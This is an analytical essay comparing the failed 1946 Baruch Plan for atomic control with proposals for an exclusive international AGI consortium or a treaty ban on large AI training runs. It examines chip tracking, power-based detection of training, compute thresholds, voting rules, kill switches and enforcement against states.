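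At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report based on the American proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, although talks continued.

During those talks, the majority of the commission worked out the Authority's powers in more detail. Its second report, in September 1947, made 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, six of them about investigating secret activities, with rules for obtaining warrants from national or international courts. The plan included these legal procedures even though an international agency would own the dangerous plants. The commission still expected much less intrusion than under a system that relied on inspection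 alone.

### Did the demand for enforcement sink the plan?

Baruch's penalties seem at first to explain the failure. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a Los Alamos laboratory history, that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the consultants' plan but immediately rejected Baruch's. Wu thinks Baruch's rigidity may have wasted a chance to bargain. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency make some decisions by majority vote, and American negotiators could have asked which ones. Wu also cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's view that the quarrel over the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", without having to discuss the technical controls.

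The disputed clause also had little military value. As Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, individual states could still go to war with a violator even if a veto stopped the Security Council from acting. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant, the United States would have faced the same choice between war and acceptance whatever the Council decided. The veto might have mattered more if a great power wanted to shield a small ally but would not fight for it. One American memorandum suggested getting round the veto by defining "armed attack" broadly enough to let states respond in self-defence to preparations for atomic war.

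Most historians doubt that dropping the clause would have saved the plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely, and in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. Holloway does not take this as evidence that they wanted an agreement, because criticising the American plan while offering a reasonable alternative would also reduce the political value of the American monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

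American leaders were hardly more willing. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by then his administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. The deepest cause, which no voting rule could have removed, was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

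The evidence favours this second explanation. The Soviet objections to foreign managers and inspectors applied to the consultants' plan as well as to Baruch's, so removing his penalties would not have answered them. Some doubt remains because Zaidi and Dafoe had far less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American. They also mention a historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in autumn 1945.

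But if enforcement includes detection as well as punishment, it was a large part of the problem under either explanation. The Soviet Union resisted the access that detection required, and neither government would give up its own programme until it trusted the controls on the other's. The consultants had hoped joint ownership would remove the rivalry that made inspection unworkable, but creating the Authority required the two main rivals to accept inspection and a ban while they were still rivals.

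Oppenheimer blamed both the Soviet and American governments for the failure. Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer (1948), in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, as saying that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer" but that Americans also had to ask why they had failed. He thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on a UN forum with little power. He also thought it contradictory for the United States to call for openness while guarding its own atomic secrets. In his address *The Open Mind*, he described the main aim of American atomic policy as "totally frustrated".

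### After the failure

The United States negotiated as if it had plenty of time. Official estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, but it tested its first in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Bush and Conant were closer in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. American planners underestimated Soviet industry and Soviet access to good uranium, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets information from the American project. A government that plans to rely on its technical lead in AI could misjudge its rivals in the same ways.

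While the United States kept its atomic lead, some Americans wanted to use it to impose the ban by force. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals also favoured preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute its rejection to a war-weary public, overconfidence about the American lead and the likelihood that the Soviet army would overrun Europe. If one great power refuses to join an international monopoly, the monopoly's supporters may have to choose between accepting a rival and threatening war.

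The consultants' plan also had a weaker technical basis than they had thought. They had warned that denatured fuel might not stay safe, and Wu noted that, a quarter of a century later, nobody had shown that denaturing worked. Without it, the power stations they meant to leave under national control would have needed much closer supervision. According to Summerscales, prospectors had found so much more uranium by the 1950s that controlling all the mines was no longer practical.

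President Eisenhower took a different approach in 1953 with his Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to make weapons. It led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects and regulates nuclear facilities but does not own the industry. Nations run the plants and an international body checks them, which is close to the system the consultants had called unworkable.

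Its results have been mixed. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful assistance and later built weapons. Soviet resistance to Western inspectors hampered safeguards for decades, until satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling made it possible to monitor many nuclear activities from outside a country's borders.

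## Whether a monopoly makes forbidden AI training easier to detect

The atomic plan suggests a strong reply to the argument for a ban. A defender of an exclusive AI project could accept that it needs enforcement but expect this to be light. If only the consortium may train AI above a set level, inspectors who find anyone else doing so don't need to ask why. The 1946 consultants similarly thought that any mine outside the Authority would be a "red light". A company could not defend itself by saying that its model was meant for medicine or that it had followed every safety rule.

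A monopoly makes forbidden AI training easier to detect only if inspectors can tell it from the lawful activities around it. A uranium mine outside the Authority would have had no lawful use, but a building full of AI chips has many, and most designs for exclusive projects would leave others in control of such buildings.

### Distinguishability and integration

Political scientists who study arms control describe dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer inspection to catch cheating when distinguishability is low. But high integration makes close inspection risky, because inspectors will see much more than they came to check. States can often cope with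 one of these problems, but seldom with both.

A comparison of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons mostly fits this pattern. Five were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached one significant agreement on these five, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

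Arms limits can be easier to agree on when each side can tell restricted weapons from permitted technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known pads, and the two governments agreed to limits without on-site inspection. Anti-satellite weapons are harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning these weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, although the end of détente also hurt them.

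Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but neither has many uses outside power stations and bombs. States could accept intrusive IAEA inspections partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

For bans on military AI, the same comparison predicts that AI will belong with cyber weapons and drones. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and inspecting the code would expose secrets from across the economy. But an exclusive project forbids all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so inspectors have the easier task of determining whether a computer is carrying out a large training run.

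### Why a large cluster proves little

Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the total.

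Much of this hardware is not used for frontier training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists advertising and content recommendations, AI features in web search, and rental to other businesses among its uses. Even OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

A cluster large enough for a forbidden training run can therefore be lawful. Inspectors who find one have to establish what the chips are doing and keep checking, because the owner can use the same chips to train a model next month. The atomic consultants wanted to avoid this work. Exceptions add to it, because even a large training run is not a violation in itself if the rules let somebody exceed the threshold to train a model for self-driving cars, or with a permit of the kind Forethought proposes.

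A consortium could remove the ambiguity by owning every large cluster, as the Atomic Development Authority would have owned the mines, so that any other large cluster would be illegal. But the consortium would then have to run the machines behind web search, online advertising and most commercial AI, which is a much bigger job than developing one advanced model. A less drastic solution is to let owners keep their chips but require every large cluster to be at a monitored site.

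### Moving the chips into monitored sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which sets out a system for detecting forbidden AI training. The agreement calls for a halt led by the United States and China, without a joint AI project, but an exclusive project could use the same arrangements to police outsiders.

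Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger site, where their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

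This again makes the mere existence of a cluster outside the system a clear sign of a violation. Inspectors who found 500 undeclared chips in a warehouse would not need to prove that anybody had trained a model on them.

Finding chips at a declared site doesn't show that anyone has broken the rules, because the chips are lawful and only some uses are forbidden. Scher and colleagues want these sites checked continuously, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of some declared work. If inspectors still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Unlike the Authority's staff, the people running the machines would work for companies or governments that might want to break the rules.

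The system would also be burdensome for the people under it. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to give written approval for any training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a university department could need both governments' permission for a modest experiment.

These inspections are sensitive because AI is highly integrated with other systems. One data centre may hold hospital records, banking systems and a rival company's unreleased model. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data, and it allows more automated checks and less physical access at sites important to national security. That might persuade armed forces to accept the system, but inspectors would have the least access to the sites rival governments most wanted to check.

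The timetable looks optimistic. The main text gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. In an appendix, clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are expected to be monitored by the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but two years are allowed for clusters of 16 to 100. Because most chips are in a few very large data centres, the system could quickly cover most of the world's computing power and still miss many small sites.

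### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The compute threshold determines whether small sites matter. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MAGIC and in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in 90 days would then take about 320 chips. Finishing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Forethought's limit, in the same time would take about 320,000.

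At the 2025 price, 320 chips cost about $10 million and 320,000 cost about $10 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. Almost any government and thousands of companies could afford the smaller cluster, but only a few governments and very large companies could afford the larger one. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut the smaller cluster to about 130 chips.

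Public data give a national total for China and company totals for the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This total excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median estimate of 660,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese data centre of that name holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how long a single training run using every chip in each stock would take to cross the two limits.

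| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored | 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| A medium-sized data centre | 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 9 hours | 12 months |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 38 minutes | 26 days |
| Chinese companies, with the median estimate of smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 23 minutes | 16 days |
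| Google | 5 million | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| The five largest American owners | 14 million | 3 minutes | 2 days |

Nobody could use a whole national stock of chips this way. The chips are in many places, most are busy with other work, and Huawei's may perform below their ratings. American companies also keep some of their chips abroad. Still, the table shows who has enough hardware. China could cross Forethought's limit in a few months with a fraction of its chips, and so could several American companies acting alone. A state without large data centres could not cross that limit in any useful time, but it could cross MAGIC's within months with a few hundred chips.

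### Finding undeclared clusters

A training run that needs 320,000 chips is very hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data centre that inspectors could find at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner doesn't try to hide it. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs, and a site with 100 can fit in a shipping container.

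The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on one test, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that if a government actively tried to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, others could not rule out its existence.

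Sales records help show how many AI chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, but they would need about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If they were scattered among small sites, they would be much harder to find, but also harder to use together.

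The red-light reply therefore works quite well for a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and badly for one of 10²⁴. A developer who wants to exceed the higher threshold within a few months needs a site that satellites can see, but can exceed the lower one with a cluster that looks like ordinary commercial equipment.

A defender of the low limit could answer that the consortium need not catch every small violator. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Its owner would probably stay behind a consortium with far more computing power. This is a good answer if the limit is meant to protect the consortium's lead, but a weaker one if the limit is low because models just above it might be dangerous in themselves, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give for their caution.

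### Checking what declared chips are doing

In 2025 and 2026, researchers made quick progress on distinguishing training from other work at sites they know about. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a regular cycle in a site's power consumption. During a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so power consumption rises and falls regularly. Serving users doesn't produce this regular cycle. A meter outside the operator's control can record the cycle without revealing the model or its data, which would reduce the risk of exposing secrets.

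In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Against the most effective of eight disguises tested, it still caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a day, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of cases. In small-scale experiments, an operator using that disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to get an equally good model. If that held for larger runs, the 320-chip cluster would need about 620 to 1,170 chips.

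These results weaken the prediction that nobody could verify a ban on AI without seeing the code, but inspections would still be needed. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, checking 1,000 sites a day would produce about one false alarm daily, so an alarm would be a reason to visit, not proof of a violation. The meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. The meter alone cannot show whether a training run is permitted. Kimpson and colleagues used a computer model of a data centre's power consumption rather than measurements from a real one.

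Measurements from real hardware cover much less equipment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden within work the operator had declared as serving users. Sensors this close to the chip give more detail, but inspectors would need to install them throughout the data centre. Chips can also report their own activity. Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which such reports identified training 98 per cent of the time, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the time in the hardest cases where the operator disguised the work.

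Other methods check whether an operator's declarations are true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes systems in which a developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. Inspectors can then rerun a short stretch to check whether one copy leads to the next. This confirms that the declared run took place, but to rule out an undeclared run on the same chips, inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, which would supply raw evidence for such checks.

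Tools for locating chips are at a similar stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspection as established but invasive. Another method, which the paper rates as non-invasive but novel, measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from trusted computers at known locations. The response time shows the maximum distance between the chip and each computer. Scher and colleagues expect reliable controls built into the chips to take another two to five years to develop, and want inspectors on site until then.

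All these methods work only if inspectors know where the chips are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on declared chips cannot rule out research and training in secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will probably become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does. In the eight sets of proposals they compared, finding hidden chips received less attention than monitoring declared ones.

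### How long this will stay possible

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. A developer who now needs 320,000 chips for a 90-day run would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 320 in a little over six, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this yearly reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At the fastest rate, the fall from 320,000 chips to 10,000 would take about ten months. Scher and colleagues propose slowing the process by banning research that makes training much more efficient. Such a ban would be harder to sustain under an exclusive project, because the project's own staff would presumably keep doing the research, and any leaks would help outsiders train with fewer chips.

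Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: losing track of the hardware, compute thresholds that no longer work, the creation of catastrophically dangerous models, and political obstacles. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and continued algorithmic progress, since a government cannot make people forget a better algorithm. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untraceable chips. Barnett considers the other four reversible, including a refusal by states to accept inspectors, since a government can later change its mind.

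Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, and gives no date by which governments must act. Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Barnett therefore recommends starting early with measures that cost relatively little. Governments could trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. The number of untraced chips matters more than their share of the total, so forbidden training could be getting harder to detect even while the largest companies own most of the world's supply.

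The most relevant deadline for an exclusive project is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes any model that could substantially speed up the development of more dangerous ones. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of others like it. Deleting it would not reassure them, because nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone.

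Forethought's consortium would aim to build AGI, which would very probably belong in this category. Anyone who stole the weights would not need a forbidden training run, and inspectors who had been looking for clusters of thousands of chips would have to look for clusters of just a few.

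## The enforcement powers that a ban on outside training requires

Enforcing the ban requires the authority to shut down a forbidden training run once it is found, and some way of deterring the next one. A company in a member state is subject to a government that can do both. A member government has no authority above it, and a state outside the project never agreed to the rules.

A lower compute limit also requires faster enforcement. A medium-sized data centre could cross MAGIC's limit in about three days, while even one the size of Huawei's Horinger site would need about a year to cross Forethought's. A year leaves time for warnings and negotiation, but with only three days, enforcers have to be able to switch the chips off almost at once, because the model will be trained long before sanctions take effect.

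### Companies in member states

A treaty binds governments, so each member has to pass a law that binds its companies. Scher and colleagues give two American precedents. Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under their draft agreement, a government that discovered a training run above the limit would have to halt it and report it to the agreement's technical body. The run could resume only with that body's approval.

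Fines alone may not deter a large company. Suppose it expects to earn $10 billion from a forbidden model and has an even chance of escaping detection. Even if it would lose all $10 billion when caught, the fine would still have to exceed another $10 billion to deter it. If the chance of detection were nine in ten, a fine of just over $1.1 billion would be enough. Regulators would therefore want controls in place before a training run starts, through licences, duties on cloud companies or on-site inspectors. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Belfield would add reports on how data centres use their chips.

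A company might respond to a ban by moving abroad, or its researchers might move without it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid members to fund, host, teach or equip prohibited research anywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft, adds that researchers who cross the coalition's red lines should risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the coalition.

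An exclusive project needs all these powers, but it may find companies easier to manage. Forethought's consortium could cancel its contract with any developer that trained a forbidden model on the side. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might run a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely under supervision, giving them less reason to break the law. Governments would also lose money if an illegal competitor reduced the consortium's profits, which should make them more eager to enforce the ban but also more tempted to use it against harmless competitors.

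### Who rules on a violation

Forethought's draft treaty treats enforcing the agreements and declaring that a non-member has lost its good standing as major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. The United States holds 52 of the 100 points of equity, and the draft does not stop an accused member from voting. The other members together have at most 48 per cent of the votes, so they cannot rule against the United States without its consent.

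Equity without votes further strengthens the American position. Companies can buy any of the 23 points on sale but cannot vote with them. There is also some doubt about whether the 10 points reserved for states in good standing carry votes, because the draft ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If *V* points carry a vote, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever *V* is 78 or less. The other holders have *V* − 52 votes, which would reach two-thirds only if *V* were at least 156.

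| Who holds voting equity | Voting points | US share | Everyone else | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments hold everything, and all of it votes | 100 | 52% | 48% | 14.7 |
| As above, but states in good standing cannot vote | 90 | 57.8% | 42.2% | 8 |
| Companies buy all 23 points on sale | 77 | 67.5% | 32.5% | None |
| Companies buy all 23, and states in good standing cannot vote | 67 | 77.6% | 22.4% | None |

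The plan's summary adds a requirement that six of the nine founders consent. This could protect an ally from the United States, but it would not help the allies punish the United States, because they would still lack the votes.

Barring the accused from voting would make a ruling easier to reach. If companies held all 23 points on sale and the United States had to abstain, 25 voting points would remain and a ruling would need 16.7. The other eight founders have 15, so they would need a little support from states in good standing. If the United States could vote, its share would have to fall to a third before the other members could rule against it. The original Intelsat's interim rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent of the votes, and its permanent rules capped the American share at 40 per cent, according to Forethought's study of the organisation. With the United States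 at that cap, the other members would hold 60 per cent, which is still less than two-thirds.

According to the same study, Intelsat made most decisions unanimously under its interim rules, so formal voting shares may matter less than they seem to. But members can agree more easily on which satellite to buy than on whether the largest shareholder has broken the rules.

A ban without a joint project has the same problem. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If doubts remain, the case can go to an Executive Council. The council at first consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so each can block a finding against itself, much as the Soviet Union could have done with the veto Baruch wanted to remove. Each can also block a surprise inspection of its territory. But under this draft, any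 party with credible evidence may act without waiting for a ruling, whereas Forethought's draft has no procedure for a deadlock.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow some very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory, and suggests separate bodies to monitor the rules and settle disputes. This separation would keep the people running the laboratory from judging their own competitors, which the shareholders of Forethought's consortium would do. An independent tribunal could also rule against the United States, although someone would still have to enforce the ruling.

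### Members that seize the project or start a second one

Forethought's main worry about members is that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. The plan therefore puts half the project's chips in the United States and half in other founding states, so that no government could seize all of them by acting at home. Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

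A kill switch makes a seizure less rewarding only if it still works once soldiers control the chips. If the switch needs a signal from abroad to shut the chips down, the soldiers can block it by cutting the cable. Scher and colleagues mention a sturdier option for their own agreement, hardware locks that stop the chips from working unless several parties keep renewing their permission.

Forethought also does not specify how many founders would have to agree to use the switch. If any one of them could use it alone, New Zealand could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could block its use.

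Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the plan, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept kill switches. It suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips and seized the project, the other eight founders could destroy the other half. The United States could still finish a training run, but one that would have taken three months on all the chips would take six.

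For the model weights, Forethought suggests a different safeguard, Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that only a set number of shares can recover it. In the simplest case, two shares are enough. If the secret is the number 7, the method could use a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. One government learns that the line is at height 10 after one step, and another learns that it is at 13 after two. Either fact alone fits a line starting at any height, but by combining them the governments can work out that the line starts at 7. To require six shares, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

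With nine founders and six shares needed to unlock the weights, the United States could not unlock them alone. Any four founders could keep them locked, and six of the other eight could unlock them without the United States. The allies would therefore have far more power over the weights than they have in a vote, and would probably do better to withhold their shares than to seek a ruling.

This protection works only while the weights are locked. The project has to unlock them on its chips to train or run the model, and a government that controls the building at that moment might copy them. It could then run the copy on other hardware that the project's kill switches can't disable. The United States could easily find such hardware, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

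Neither safeguard would prevent a member from secretly training a separate model on its own chips. The other founders could respond by cutting off supplies. Forethought lists this, along with selling to China instead, among the threats that the Netherlands and other chip-industry countries could use to bring the United States into the project. They could make the same threats later, but an embargo on new equipment would not disable chips that are already running. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with "a decisive strategic advantage".

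A consortium also has to guard against its own staff. Hausenloy and colleagues would make MAGIC's scientists sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and non-compete clauses barring them from similar projects after they leave. In a proposal for a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse asks for response plans in case somebody steals the weights or tries to seize power from inside. Some of this danger therefore comes from building a very powerful model in one place, however many governments own it.

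### States outside the project

A non-member has no obligations to the consortium, so the consortium can only withhold benefits and trade from it or use force. Forethought's draft treaty relies on withholding them, so a state that loses its good standing also loses AI-related trade and all the benefits of that standing.

The draft has no smaller penalties for minor violations. A government that once let a company exceed the limit by 10% would face the same penalty as one that set out to build a rival AGI. After receiving the full penalty, the first government would have little reason to avoid larger violations. The consortium could easily fix this, for example by suspending a government's access to its models for a month after a minor violation.

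The benefits that the state forfeits include the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. The draft contains no threat of force, but a government that lost this promise would have reason to fear that force might be used.

Scher and colleagues explicitly allow force, and their measures apply to both members and non-members. Governments would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any party could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. In an emergency, a party could skip the early steps.

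The draft limits these attacks, which it calls Protective Actions. They must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must announce publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The Executive Council reviews each attack, although the United States or China could block any criticism of its own attacks. Other parties agree not to treat a lawful attack as a provocation or to retaliate. A party whose data centre has just been bombed might retaliate anyway, and a non-member would not have agreed to any of this.

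Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq, another of their cases, had nuclear weapons at the time. They also discuss North Korea, where sanctions did not stop the nuclear programme. Military steps against China or Russia would carry a risk of nuclear war that the Iranian cases did not.

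An exclusive consortium would also find it harder to justify using force. Scher and colleagues justify force as self-defence because they think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and the states enforcing the rule would obey it themselves. A consortium would be attacking a state for something the consortium was also doing, so it would have to persuade the world that its own AGI was safe enough and the other state's was not.

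### The powers compared

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a ban but no joint project, so comparing it with the exclusive designs shows which powers a ban needs and which a project adds.

| Power | Ban alone | Exclusive project | Effect of the joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a company's run | National law; governments halt the run and report it | National law; duties on cloud companies | Same, perhaps easier if leading companies work for the project |
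| License exceptions | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The consortium | Same, but the licensor is also a competitor |
| Control chip supplies | Monitored factories; a presumption against sales to non-members | Export controls; priority for the project | Same, perhaps easier if suppliers share the profits |
| Rule on violations | American and Chinese consensus | Two-thirds of weighted votes | Same |
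| Punish outsiders | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure and military action | Loss of benefits and trade; sanctions in some designs | More to withhold, but force is harder to justify |
| Control the research | Bans on work that makes training more efficient | The project continues such work and must keep it secret | Heavier |
| Handle withdrawal | 12 months' notice; the leaver gives up its large clusters | Little or nothing specified | Heavier, because the leaver takes knowledge with it |
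| Protect new frontier weights | Not needed if the ban holds | Split weights; secure sites | Added |
| Stop members seizing the project | No project to seize | Kill switches; dispersed data centres | Added |

The fourth premise, that a prohibition needs detection, rulings and sanctions, holds for both kinds of agreement. The joint project replaces none of these powers, but it makes a few of them easier to use, mainly by giving the enforcers something valuable to withhold. They can quickly cut off a state's access to the best AI model and easily restore it, with little harm to themselves, whereas trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

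But a ban without a joint project can also offer benefits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters and giving poorer countries technical help. These benefits would probably be worth less than a share in AGI, so the joint project has the more attractive offer as long as outsiders believe it will succeed and keep its promises.

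Inspectors for an exclusive project do not have to prove what a forbidden run was for, but states can also adopt a rule that shifts the burden of proof without owning a laboratory together. The draft by Scher and colleagues does this in one clause, by presuming that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

Under the draft's strict ban, a withdrawing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during the 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China complying. An exclusive project would need similar terms for hardware, but it could do nothing about what the departing state's scientists remembered.

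### Enforcement by the countries that control chips

A defender of either scheme can answer that most of the hard cases will never arise, because a coalition that controls the chip supply can enforce a ban without universal membership. The MIRI Technical Governance Team makes this case in detail. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three Korean and American firms that dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. If these suppliers refused to sell to outsiders, the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The coalition would also monitor its own data centres to prevent outsiders from renting computing power there.

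Denying a state new chips works well if it starts with few and the limit on training compute is high. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the state would need about 80 years to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so nobody would have to threaten it. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips would reach it in about a month, and denying the state new ones would achieve little.

China is much harder to restrain this way. Suppose a complete chip embargo began tomorrow and China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including the median estimate of smuggled chips. If those chips were retired in equal numbers over five years, then for about four years China would still have enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 90 days. This estimate excludes any chips Huawei would make in the meantime and any progress in algorithms.

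The MIRI team accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips have to join. It assumes a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies when it claims that outsiders could hardly make state-of-the-art hardware. A chip coalition therefore needs the members that are hardest to recruit and to punish, even though it does not need every country. The nine founding countries that Forethought proposes include neither China nor Taiwan.

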